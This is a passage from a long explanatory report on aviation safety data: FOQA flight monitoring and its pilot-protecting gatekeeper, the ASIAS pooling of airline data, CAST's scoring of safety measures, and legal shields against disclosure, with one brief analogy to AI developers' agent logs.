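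Airlines dealt with that last worry by keeping crew names from managers. At the start of processing, the software hides information that could identify the crew, and only a gatekeeper can link a recording to a particular flight or pilot. The gatekeeper is normally a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. The airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement before anyone contacts a crew, and the gatekeeper usually calls the crew. The FAA's sample plan also includes a company promise never to discipline a pilot because of FOQA data.

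In the example of the fast approach, the gatekeeper might phone the captain and learn that a controller had asked her to keep her speed up because of traffic behind. The gatekeeper can pass on that explanation without her name. If other crews say the same about that runway, the airline can raise the issue with the FAA, whose controllers gave the instruction. If she was late in slowing down, the gatekeeper can talk it over with her as a fellow pilot, and she has less reason to be defensive than she would with her boss.

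Under the sample plan, the gatekeeper has seven business days after the FOQA office receives the data to contact the crew. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details. The aircraft may have carried the recording for up to 20 days before that office received it, so a pilot could get a call about an approach four weeks after flying it, when she may remember little about it.

This protection also means that an airline knows less about its own pilots. A safety manager who sees ten fast approaches can't tell whether ten captains flew them or just one. The gatekeeper could find out while the names are still available, but the airline has to trust the gatekeeper to notice a pilot with a persistent problem and act on it. Pilots accepted monitoring because its terms left that judgment to someone from their own side. A manager might reasonably want the names, but the airline would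 probably lose the union's cooperation if it insisted on getting them.

### Voluntary in the United States, compulsory in Europe

The gatekeeper protects pilots from their employer, and a federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, protects both pilots and airlines from the FAA. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the notice that introduced the regulation, says that airlines and pilots' unions strongly supported monitoring but would not continue it without such a rule.

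The FAA's draft rule of July 2000 offered weaker protection than the final rule. It would have barred the agency from using the data to punish, but let it use them in enforcement meant to correct a problem. Congress had told the FAA in April 2000 to propose protection for everything except criminal or deliberate acts. The final rule followed that instruction and dropped the distinction between punishment and correction.

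No US airline has to have a FOQA program, and an airline can run one without asking the FAA. But it gets the protection only if it does the following:

1. It obtains the FAA's approval for a plan that describes what data it will collect and how it will analyze them.
2. It gives the FAA aggregate data, meaning summary statistics from many flights.
3. It takes corrective action when the data show that safety requires it, and tells the FAA what it did.

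The airline is mainly responsible for deciding when something needs correcting, since only it can see the data from individual flights. If the FAA thinks the airline has ignored a problem, the agency can withdraw its approval. The airline can then keep running the program, but it loses the protection for any new data it collects. This sanction is mild, and it probably has to be, because an airline that felt threatened could leave the program and the FAA would lose the data altogether. The FAA still lists the 2004 circular on these programs as active.

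European rules require operators to run a flight data monitoring program for airplanes with a maximum takeoff mass of more than 27,000 kilograms. A Boeing 737 is well above that weight. The British version of the rule is in the UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. The standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, uses the same threshold, as does national guidance such as the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Analysis Program (FDAP) Advisory Circular*.

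The European rule gives regulators more certainty about coverage. The UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* says the rule applies to every aircraft above the threshold, not just a subset the operator selects. An American airline can begin with one aircraft type, and the FAA, in its guide, expects a new program to start with about 15 to 25 aircraft. The airline can also end its program at any time.

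But the European rule also requires the programs to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. A government that compels an airline to analyze its recordings still can't easily make a captain be frank about why she was 23 knots too fast. Making a program compulsory also doesn't guarantee that it will be good, and EASA has amended its guidance with the stated aim of making these programs more effective.

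### What flight data and staff reports each reveal

An airline knows how many flights its flight data cover, so it can calculate how often something happens, which it can seldom do from reports. An AI developer's closest equivalent would be its logs of what its AI agents did, which also don't depend on anyone choosing to report.

But an airline's software can find only the events that the airline has defined. In the earlier case of the wrong altitude entry, the recording would show an ordinary descent and then a short climb. FOQA would probably miss the error, because none of the FAA's suggested events compares the aircraft's altitude with the controller's instruction. The captain's report would identify the wrong entry and might explain how it happened.

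The crew's report is less dependable than the recording for the fast approach, because they landed without trouble and may have forgotten about it by the time they reached the gate. The recording shows the speed to the nearest knot, but only the crew can say whether they were tired, distracted or following a controller's request.

Flight data and reports are most useful together, and the FAA recommends combining FOQA with an airline's reporting program. When United looked into one of its crews' early descent toward Dulles in 1974, it tested the chart on several other pilots. With recordings from its other flights into Dulles, it could also have checked whether other crews had made the same descent.

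## Pooling data across airlines

An airline can use its own flight data to work out how often its crews approach too fast, but it needs information from other airlines to tell whether that rate is unusual, or whether another airline has already found a hazard that its own crews will soon face. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which MITRE operates, pools airlines' data to answer such questions.

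### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose something dangerous happens once per million flights, at random and equally often at every airline. An airline with 300,000 flights a year would average 0.3 events a year and have a 74 percent chance (e^-0.3) of seeing none in a given year. A pool of 10 million flights would average ten events. The table also includes a business-jet operator with 1,000 flights a year, which the Flight Safety Foundation describes as very busy for that part of aviation.

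| Flights per year | Expected events | Chance of none | Chance of none if the risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 55% |
| 10 million | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A year without an event therefore tells the airline little. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, the airline would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. If it has one event, it will calculate a rate of 3.3 per million, more than three times the true rate. The pooled estimate is also approximate, since a count from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable when the average is ten. But a doubling of the risk would probably show up in the pool, while the airline would have almost no way of noticing it from its own data.

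This calculation assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. A hazard at one airport or on one type of aircraft can disappear in a national average, so analysts need to know the location and aircraft type for each event. Those details can also identify the airline, which is one reason airlines care who handles the data.

### How an operator joins

An operator joins by signing a memorandum of understanding with MITRE, not the FAA. It must keep supplying at least one kind of safety data, such as flight recordings or staff reports, with identifying details removed. Members may use what they learn only for safety, not for commercial, punitive or legal purposes. They can share it within their company but can't discuss it on social media. MITRE holds the data, so people can't get it by filing a freedom-of-information request with the FAA.

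Airlines did not trust this arrangement at first. MITRE says it had to show them that it could protect their data, keep it anonymous and produce analyses they could use. The FAA (2020) told Congress that in the early years airlines would take part only if their flight data stayed on servers in their own data centers. MITRE had to search those servers over a network, which was inefficient. The airlines agreed to central storage once they trusted the program more. Each operator still owns the data it submits, and other members cannot access it directly.

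ASIAS has six guiding principles:

1. Members use the information only to find, monitor and reduce system-wide safety problems, never to punish.
2. They submit sensitive data voluntarily.
3. The data are de-identified.
4. Members work out their roles and responsibilities together.
5. All members can find out how the program uses the data.
6. A joint body, since 2024 the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST), protects members' trust and makes sure that each analysis is sound and relevant.

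The program grew quickly, though accounts of its first year differ. ASIAS says that seven airlines signed up. In MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum mentions four that initially agreed to share data. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counts 11 original members. The table uses ASIAS's figure for 2007 and takes the others from the audit, the FAA's report to Congress, and *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

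| Date | Airlines | Recorded flights | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 | under 1 million | not given |
| August 2009 | 22 | over 5 million | over 50,000 |
| January 2013 | 44 | over 9 million | over 136,000 |
| March 2020 | 45 | over 31 million | about 500,000 |

By its fifteenth anniversary, the program had 46 airlines, which operated over 99 percent of US airline flights. More than 220 operators belong today, so most are not airlines. The non-airline members include corporate flight departments, flight schools and helicopter operators.

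The pool covers less of the flying than its membership suggests. In 2013 the members accounted for 95 percent of airline operations, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41 percent. Some members had no monitoring program, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. Several types of small airliner were missing entirely, including some that made more than 100,000 flights a year.

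### Matching records of the same flight

Airlines remove crew and company names before sending any data. MITRE then checks the quality of the data and removes details that could identify a flight, such as the aircraft's registration number.

This protection used to make the data harder to use. In the earlier example of the wrong altitude entry, MITRE would have received the captain's report, the flight recording and the radar track, but analysts could not have matched the report to the recording. Michael Basehore, who managed the program for the FAA, told Rosenkrans in 2009 that linking them would have been wonderful but was impossible with de-identified data. Analysts had to compare groups of similar events instead.

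In 2015 the members agreed to let MITRE combine records flight by flight, a process the program calls fusion. MITRE joins radar data from the whole route into one track, then adds the flight recording, reports from pilots and controllers, the weather and sometimes the radio conversation. The FAA says procedures encrypt and remove flight-specific details, so analysts can study a flight without learning whose it was.

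In the case of the wrong altitude entry, radar would show whether another aircraft was close, and the radio recording would show what the controller had said. In 2021 ASIAS completed a study of abnormal signals from the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. ASIAS says the study was possible only with fused data. But fusing the data took a lot of work, and in early 2020 analysts were still doing much of it by hand.

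### Comparing one airline with the rest

Members can log in to a private website to compare their figures with those of all members combined. Don Carter of Southwest Airlines told Rosenkrans that his airline's figures had been improving, but it had to guess whether its operation was very safe or just safer than before. The benchmark could help the airline decide whether to keep working on an old problem or move to another.

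Airlines have to measure the same thing for this to work. In 2009, ASIAS analysts and 22 airlines agreed that an approach was too fast if the aircraft flew more than 30 knots above its reference landing speed for at least three seconds below 500 feet. The hypothetical approach in the section on flight data, at 23 knots above that speed, broke the airline's own limit but would not count as too fast under this definition. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, published another set of ASIAS definitions, with a standard limit of 20 knots and an "egregious" limit of 35. Under those definitions, an approach counts as unstable only if it exceeds at least three criteria.

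Southwest spent longer than it expected checking its first benchmarks. Its safety director, Tim Logan, said that airlines flew different aircraft in different conditions and their recordings varied in quality. Even counting ground-proximity warnings was difficult, because the warning systems had different data problems. An airline that was new to flight monitoring might also send in false events without realizing it. A poor result could therefore come mainly from the equipment or the data rather than from how the crews flew.

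The website can help answer questions about a particular place. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the safety committee of the National Business Aviation Association, used it to assess the risk of running off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway, and he could see which runways had the problem.

### Who approves a study

If members can't answer a question using the website, they can propose a directed study, in which a team works with more of the raw data. Until the program was reorganized in 2024, an Executive Board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve each study, so neither the FAA nor an airline could start one alone. Studies of private flying also needed approval from that sector's safety committee. FAA staff could serve on the study teams, but the agency could not see which operator the data came from or use the data for enforcement.

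The board sent findings about airlines to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which decides what to do about them. ASIAS had completed seven directed studies by January 2013 and ten by August 2015. Later work included a 2019 analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Terrain warnings near Oakland

The first directed study began after pilots reported concerns about the number of "Terrain, Terrain" warnings they received while approaching airports in mountainous areas. Many of the warnings seemed wrong or too cautious. They came from a more advanced version of the ground proximity warning system that the FAA ordered airlines to install after TWA Flight 514 crashed.

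Such warnings can make an aircraft less safe because crews learn to ignore them and might one day ignore a real one. Logan said some Southwest crews had been deciding that there was no hazard at the moment and carrying on.

MITRE combined the reports with flight recordings and government data, and found a pattern near Oakland, California. Part of the problem was that several minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest altitudes at which controllers may direct aircraft by radar, did not suit the surrounding terrain, so a crew could follow a controller's instructions exactly and still set off the warning.

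Don Gunther, a vice president at Continental Airlines who co-chaired both CAST and the ASIAS board, said airlines analyzing their own warnings would not have discovered this. They could not have corrected it either, because the FAA sets those altitudes. The FAA then looked for the same pattern at every airport the airlines used and found it at others.

ASIAS finished the study in 2008, and CAST adopted three measures in 2009. The FAA would correct the altitudes where warnings were frequent. It would also introduce approaches that used more precise navigation. A trial at Oakland had shown that these approaches kept aircraft on a repeatable path around high ground. Airlines would update the software and terrain maps in their warning systems and install satellite positioning.

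Jay Pardee, the FAA official in charge of the analysis, said that these measures could eliminate more than 98 percent of the unnecessary warnings. He said this before the measures were in place, so the figure doesn't show whether they worked.

### Collision warnings at Denver

The second directed study dealt with another warning system on airliners, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if one comes too close. Airlines kept bringing up these instructions at meetings, and several had studied them using their own recordings. Southwest could see where its crews had received one but not which other aircraft had caused it. MITRE could add the radar data. It plotted 38,100 of these instructions from databases that covered about 3 million flights between 2006 and 2008.

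Frequent collision warnings became a persistent problem at Denver after work on runway 16R finished in 2004, according to FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022). OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, puts the parallel runway, 16L, only 2,600 feet away. The warning system's designers had not allowed for aircraft flying side by side so close together at such a high-altitude airport, particularly when crews were approaching by sight. The system could therefore tell a crew to maneuver when both aircraft were where they should be.

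Some of these instructions led crews to break off landings or make unstable approaches, and forced some aircraft below the minimum altitudes for the approach. In 2010 CAST asked the FAA to change operating practices at Denver so that crews would receive fewer of these instructions.

In June 2019 Denver's controllers began keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically as they converged on the two approaches. Warnings decreased while aircraft were converging but increased on the final approach, and the overall rate stayed about the same.

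Meanwhile, in about 17 percent of operations, crews appeared to have selected a mode that points out nearby aircraft but gives no instruction to climb or descend, even though they were still converging with other traffic. The crews of about 20 percent of aircraft on these approaches changed to that mode after an instruction. This stopped the unnecessary instructions but would also have stopped a necessary one. The FAA worried that crews were also becoming less responsive to warnings elsewhere.

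In 2022 ASIAS supplied the analysis for a joint FAA and industry team, which chose to angle the approach to runway 16R by 3 degrees. The angle adds about 1,600 feet to the distance between the two paths at five nautical miles from the point where the angled path meets the runway's centerline. According to the FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R at Denver*, studies showed that this would prevent the unwanted instructions while crews kept the system fully on. The new approaches took effect on November 30, 2023, which was 13 years after CAST's request and 19 years after the warnings began.

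In both studies, the pool was useful because it combined data that no airline had together, such as its own recordings and the positions of other airlines' aircraft. The warnings were frequent, so the benefit didn't come from gathering more examples of a rare event. The Denver case also suggests that finding a shared problem can be much quicker than fixing it.

### InfoShare

Members also learn from one another in person at InfoShare, a closed meeting that the FAA hosts twice a year. About 800 people attended in 2015, up from more than 500 in 2013. Charbonneau said the meetings were probably the most outstanding part of membership.

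ASIAS uses discussions at InfoShare to decide what to look for in its data. The collision-warning study and the common definition of an unstable approach both began with concerns that airlines raised there.

Outsiders learn about this work only when CAST adopts a measure or the FAA publishes a safety notice. The FAA doesn't give copies of the slides even to those who attend.

### Pools outside the United States

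MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* describes a three-year trial that began in 2017 with Singapore, the Philippines, Indonesia and Japan. Each country regulates its own airspace, so the Flight Safety Foundation drew up rules that suited all four governments. MITRE acted as the trusted third party. It found that aircraft came dangerously close to each other more often near the borders between countries, a pattern that a single national program might miss.

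Part of the data for that trial came from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which already had it from airlines. IATA is neither a competitor nor a regulator, but unlike MITRE, it represents one of the parties, because it is the airlines' trade association. ASIAS also works with the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, on Europe's pooled program, Data4Safety. It gives safety groups in the Americas and the Asia Pacific its definitions and combined results, so they can compare trends without exchanging records of individual flights.

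### What inspectors could not see

The protections that persuaded airlines to join also kept the data from FAA inspectors. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in 2013 that only about 70 FAA accounts had access to confidential data, most of them held by people who worked on CAST or ASIAS. Inspectors who oversaw airlines could not see even the national trends. The FAA had said it would start sharing those trends with them in 2010, but had since postponed this to December 2015.

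The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts at 26 field offices, and 475 of 893 replied. About 37 percent of those who replied knew nothing about ASIAS. Of the 292 who knew about it, 74 percent thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. For example, an inspector overseeing an airline that was about to start flying to a new airport could have checked whether other airlines had problems there.

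The FAA said it had never intended the confidential data to be used for surveillance of airlines. This is a good reason to keep an airline's records from its inspector, but a weaker reason to withhold national trends, which were all the auditors were asking for. A trend could still expose an airline that was the only operator of a certain aircraft, but the FAA could leave out such cases.

The auditors also examined the FAA's plan for ASIAS to identify risks before they caused any incident, by finding unusual groups of flights and estimating how likely each dangerous condition was. The plan ran through 2018. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) audited ASIAS again, the FAA did not expect to have predictive capabilities fully in place until 2025, and inspectors still had no access to national trends. The auditors also found that the FAA lacked a robust way to prioritize requests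 for analysis. The FAA agreed to all the recommendations in both audits.

### The reorganization of 2024

By then aviation had separate safety teams for airlines, private flying, helicopters and drones. CAST gathered nearly 100 experts from government and industry, who recommended putting these teams under one national framework and improving the governance of ASIAS. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the new USAST, which oversees the other teams.

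Under the new system, an ASIAS working group first assesses a possible problem and shares its assessment with a national safety assurance team. That team decides whether to analyze the problem further and whether to enter it in the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry, a central list of problems that may affect more than one company or part of aviation. Staff gather the available data on each entry, and USAST decides which entries take priority. In principle, this addresses the auditors' complaint about priorities.

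According to USAST, a problem that affects several companies or sectors qualifies as systemic if it also meets one of these conditions:

- existing procedures appear inadequate to deal with it
- it probably carries a raised risk that nobody has fully assessed
- an urgent change to the aviation system could weaken existing protections
- it is highly visible, or may become so

The last condition lets a problem onto the list because of public attention, even if the data don't suggest much danger. That may be realistic for a body that includes government officials, but it could take analysts away from hazards that get less attention.

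The new structure was operating in 2026, but parts of it were unfinished. After a March meeting, Commercial UAV News reported that the drone team had joined and the registry was active. The FAA had proposed in August 2025 to shield submissions to the registry from public disclosure, but the final terms were still uncertain. In July, VAI (2026), a helicopter industry association that hosted a USAST meeting, still described the team as newly formed. The FAA was also replacing its separate public website for non-confidential data and planned to shut down the old one on September 1.

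The predictive tools have probably fallen behind schedule again. The FAA had told the auditors to expect them in 2025, but ASIAS lists 2025 as the year it started to develop and introduce its modernized system.

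## How shared findings become agreed safety measures

Neither MITRE's analysts nor the airlines could correct the altitudes that led to the false terrain warnings near Oakland. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought together the organizations that could act on such findings. Its members developed a method for choosing among hundreds of proposals and agreed to carry out the chosen ones voluntarily. CAST calls each adopted measure a safety enhancement.

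### Members and consensus

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), described its rules in AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. One co-chair came from industry and one from government. The members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, two pilots' unions, the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense. Airlines belonged through their trade associations, and many also took part directly. In slides from about 2008, CAST lists the NTSB only as an observer.

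Each member organization sent senior officials with the authority to commit it to specific actions. They could consult their colleagues first, but CAST expected every member to support a measure once the group had agreed on it. Representatives could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

Because decisions required consensus, a member could refuse a measure it thought unworkable. This probably made members more willing to carry out the measures they did accept. Many of the people affected by these measures had helped write them. ALPA's *Runway Incursions* names five union representatives, three of them current or retired airline captains, on a team that worked to prevent runway collisions. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *SE013 DIP*, a plan for training controllers, records that the controllers' union had no major concerns about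 the proposed bulletin.

Airlines adopt CAST's safety measures voluntarily, but the FAA expects them to assess the risks that CAST identifies and take appropriate action, and its inspectors follow up. An airline can decide that a measure doesn't suit its operation. If it hasn't evaluated the risk, though, the inspector may put it under closer surveillance.

### From accident reports to proposals

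At CAST, an analysis team studied a type of accident and proposed ways to prevent it, and an implementation team then worked out which proposals were worth carrying out. The first analysis team started in the fall of 1997 with controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realizing the danger.

The team took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries and set out the sequence of events in each. It then identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the original investigators had not noted explicitly. For each problem, the team proposed interventions and judged how well each one would work against such accidents.

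TWA Flight 514 illustrates this process, though it crashed long before CAST began its studies. One event was the crew's descent to 1,800 feet. One problem was that the controller's clearance included no minimum altitude for the distance still to fly, and a possible intervention would be to require controllers to state one. Another problem was the captain's decision that the higher minimum on the chart didn't apply to him. That would call for a different intervention, such as training or a clearer chart.

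The method produced far more ideas for interventions than anyone could carry out. The first team proposed 106, the team on approach and landing accidents proposed 192, and the team on loss of control proposed 292.

### How CAST scored an intervention

The implementation team for approach and landing accidents explained its scoring in Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001). It used this formula:

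**Score = overall effectiveness × feasibility**

The analysis team had already rated effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 6. The implementation team rated feasibility from 1 to 3, by averaging its answers to six questions:

- Is the intervention technically possible?
- Can someone pay for it?
- Will it work in normal operations?
- Can the parties finish it in time?
- Can they do it without a lengthy regulatory process?
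- Will the public accept it?

Small groups of specialists gave the first feasibility ratings, and the whole team then changed them until everyone agreed.

One proposal was to fit airliners with terrain awareness and warning systems, which compare an aircraft's position with a stored map and warn the crew about high ground ahead. The analysis team rated its effectiveness at 5, and the implementation team listed its feasibility as 2.2. The published score, which is the product of the two, is 10.8 rather than 11.0, apparently because the team multiplied before rounding. If the six feasibility ratings added up to 13, their average was about 2.17, and five times the unrounded average is about 10.8.

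| Proposal | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the design of checklists | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Install terrain awareness and warning systems | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Set criteria for abandoning unstable approaches | 4 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Require electronic or mechanical checklists | 2.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Keep manuals complete, accurate and in use | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The team set the cutoff at 5.1. It had sorted the 192 interventions into 20 projects, and any project with at least one intervention above the cutoff became a high priority. Lower-scoring interventions in the same project could also go ahead if they didn't need much extra time or money. Thirteen projects qualified, but an earlier team had already dealt with several of them. After the rest were combined further, five projects went to CAST for implementation and one became a research project.

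CAST's members approved the five projects in outline before the team wrote detailed plans. Each plan specified the actions, the deadlines and the organization responsible for each action. CAST gave final approval only after its members had taken the plans back to their organizations and confirmed that they would supply the people and money.

This method didn't work well for data sharing itself. The analysis team did not rate the effectiveness of several proposals, including flight-data monitoring, a program for sharing safety information, and no-blame reporting with protection from lawsuits and prosecution. Such programs help people find hazards, so it is hard to judge which past accidents they would have prevented. CAST adopted flight-data monitoring and airlines' own reporting programs anyway, and listed both among its completed enhancements by about 2008. The implementation team rated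 the feasibility of the information-sharing program at 2.8 out of 3, but that of no-blame reporting with legal protection at only 1.7.

### What the whole plan was expected to prevent

CAST also wanted to know how much all its measures would reduce the risk together. It set up a permanent measurement team, which gave each accident in a historical data set a score for severity and estimated how far each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident. The share of past risk that the plan would remove can be expressed as:

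**Risk reduction = sum of (severity × chance of prevention) ÷ sum of severity**

This hypothetical example has three past accidents and two measures:

| Accident | Severity | Prevented by A | Prevented by B | Prevented by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The percentages for the first accident can't be added, because they total 110. If the measures work independently, both fail in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of cases, so at least one works in the other 80 percent. Together, the measures would remove (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.03) ÷ 1.6, or 58 percent of the risk. If each covered only half of all flights, again independently, the figure would fall to 34 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many airlines carry out the measures, as well as on experts' judgments about accidents whose causes they already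 know.

By the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year, the measurement team put the reduction at 73 percent. Matthews presents this as a fall in the risk of fatal accidents, but the team estimated it from past accidents. The 83 percent cut that CAST reported was in the actual accident rate.

The team also estimated what accidents cost, spread over every US airline flight:

| | Without the plan | With the plan |
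|---|---|---|
| Accident cost per flight | $90 | $32 |
| Accident cost per year | about $1.05 billion | about $0.37 billion |

CAST expected its plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year. On these figures, each dollar spent would save roughly $16. CAST's own members made these estimates, but the plan would lose money only if the estimates were badly wrong.

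CAST used a chart to compare the costs and benefits of four packages: the measures already completed, those measures plus the rest of the approved plan at its 2007 level of implementation, the same combination at its 2020 level, and everything its implementation teams had proposed. CAST did not fund the proposals outside the approved plan, which according to Matthews would have been prohibitively expensive and added little safety. The chart's cost scale runs up to $10 billion, which suggests that the full list would have cost many times more than the approved plan.

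The loss-of-control team explained its estimates in more detail in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014). The team studied accidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude or speed. It valued preventing one crash that would kill everyone aboard at about $1 billion, mostly from the government's standard figure of $9.1 million per life. It predicted that 11 new enhancements would cut the risk of such accidents in the United States by about 80 percent by 2025, with benefits six to ten times their cost.

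### Terrain warnings in the cockpit

Flying into terrain killed 2,396 people on airliners worldwide from 1987 through 1996, almost a third of all deaths in airline accidents. CAST received its first analysis team's report on these crashes in November 1998, and the implementation team then put terrain awareness and warning systems into its plan.

The proposal that CAST's teams scored had called for regulators to require the equipment. In March 2000 the FAA adopted a rule, 14 CFR 121.354, that required it on airliners built after March 29, 2002, and gave airlines until March 29, 2005 to install it on their older turbine-powered aircraft. The older aircraft were the harder case because airlines had to pay to modify planes already in service.

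CAST's teams had also seen that crews might ignore terrain warnings. The 2001 list includes proposals to reduce false warnings from the older system, to use flight data to find crews who failed to respond, and to research why they didn't respond. The last two were not rated. The Oakland study showed that false warnings were still a problem with the new equipment. The FAA says that reports of them fell after CAST acted in 2009, but it gives no figure.

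### Acting before an accident

CAST's early method was limited because its teams could only study the causes of accidents that had already happened. As the major types of accident became rarer, the teams also had less to study.

The runway collision team was early to look beyond accident data. It examined only five accident reports, but hundreds of FAA reports of controller and pilot errors and more than a year of confidential reports from airline pilots (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). CAST later asked its measurement team to develop ways to find risks in incident data before they led to accidents.

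Analysts still used the accident studies to decide what to look for. By about 2008, CAST's teams had written more than 450 problem statements describing what contributed to accidents. When analysts identified a new hazard, they compared its causes with a master list of these factors. If they found a match, they could check whether the existing measures were working, and if not, they could develop new ones.

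According to ASIAS, in 2014 CAST adopted three enhancements that were its first based entirely on proactive data from the pooled program, without an earlier accident or incident. The program had analyzed area navigation departures, in which aircraft leave an airport along a path of points programmed into their flight computers. It found that some aircraft were straying from these paths, which could bring them too close to other traffic or high ground. Straying from an assigned route is arguably an incident itself, but CAST acted without waiting for anyone to be hurt or nearly hurt.

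A precursor is harder to score than an accident because analysts may have little evidence of how often it leads to one. Suppose aircraft stray from their departure paths 1,000 times a year, and a measure would prevent half of those deviations. If one deviation in 100,000 leads to a collision, the measure prevents one collision every 200 years. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the measure prevents one every 20 years and is worth ten times as much. Analysts could soon tell from the recordings whether the deviations had fallen by half, but they might have to wait decades to see any change in the number of collisions.

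By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 enhancements, and the latest 22 were based on data from the pool.

### Cheap measures, outsiders and follow-through

The scoring formula favors measures that are easy to carry out. A proposal rated 4 for effectiveness and 1.2 for feasibility would score 4.8 and miss the 2001 cutoff, while the proposal about manuals passed with little more than half that effectiveness. The formula also favors voluntary action, because measures that need lengthy rulemaking lose points. The members who rated feasibility often represented the organizations that would have to pay.

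Some of the measures CAST chose were undemanding. Its 2001 maintenance project was meant to re-emphasize existing rules, and three of the project's four actions have completion dates in 1997 and 1998, before CAST had formed the implementation team. The fourth was for airlines to check that they were following the guidance. The aim of the safety culture project was for chief executives to be "more visible and more effective" by May 2001, which would be hard to verify.

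The 2014 team set its cutoff at 4.7 only after looking at the ranking, partly to keep a reasonable balance between design, training and operations. It adopted three design features for new aircraft, including an alert that tells pilots how to recover from a steep bank. It thought these features could also make existing models significantly safer, but it asked manufacturers only to study whether adding them to those models was feasible.

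CAST's main answer is that it has limited money and should spend it where it prevents the most harm. This is reasonable, since a cheap checklist that prevents crashes is better than an expensive device that prevents few. CAST also sent some expensive, long-term ideas to research so that they wouldn't be lost. The 2014 team said it used the highest cost estimates the parties supplied. That makes the predicted benefits more credible, but a company could also make a measure it disliked look less worthwhile by submitting a high estimate.

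CAST's members do not represent every airline or country, so the 2001 team recommended publishing its report and sending it to the major US aviation organizations and their international counterparts. The FAA could also send guidance to US airlines that had taken no part in the work. Abroad, CAST worked with regional safety groups, and by 2007 China had committed to 27 of CAST's enhancements. But neither a published report nor a government's commitment means that airlines have carried out the measures.

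Following through was a concern from the beginning. GAO concluded in *Aviation Safety* that effective implementation was the critical next step for the wider FAA program. CAST therefore put one organization in charge of coordinating each project and others in charge of its individual actions, and a separate team monitored progress. For pilot training on unstable approaches and recovery from unusual attitudes, the plan set these deadlines:

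1. The airlines' trade association would write a training guide by June 2001.
2. The FAA would issue a bulletin in August strongly recommending the training.
3. The FAA would find out by October which airlines weren't providing it.
4. The FAA would check again by August 2002.

This was a good design, because the FAA didn't have to write a rule before approaching the airlines that had done nothing. But CAST's public progress figures were much less informative. Its slides from about 2008 list 47 of 70 enhancements as complete but don't show how many airlines had adopted each one. The 2001 team's predictions were based on full implementation, so readers needed to know how close the airlines had come to it.

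## Legal protection for shared data and what secrecy costs

A pilot or airline that shares safety information could suffer for it in four ways. The FAA could use it to punish them, and a journalist or competitor could get it through a freedom-of-information request. After a crash, the victims' families could demand it in a lawsuit. An airline could use an employee's report to discipline that employee. The United States deals with each risk separately.

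| Risk | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FAA enforcement | Regulations and FAA policies for each reporting program | Reckless or deliberate conduct, and evidence from other sources |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Two federal statutes and an FAA regulation | Information that no longer identifies anyone |
| Lawsuits | Court orders that limit who may read the documents | Judges disagree on whether an airline can withhold staff reports |
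| Discipline by the employer | Agreements between the airline, the union and the FAA | Any party can leave |

Legal protection for shared safety data is strongest against freedom-of-information requests and weakest in lawsuits. Pilots' protection from their own employer depends on an agreement that can easily lapse, as happened at Delta in 2006.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Congress began to shield aviation safety data from such requests in 1996, with 49 U.S.C. 40123. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, the FAA may not disclose safety or security information that people provide voluntarily if it makes certain findings first. The FAA set out the procedure in 14 CFR Part 193, which it adopted through FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily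 Submitted Information* (2001). It has to issue an order for each type of information, after giving notice, and find that:

1. people provide the information voluntarily
2. it relates to safety or security
3. disclosure would discourage people from providing it
4. receiving it helps the FAA carry out its safety and security responsibilities
5. withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities

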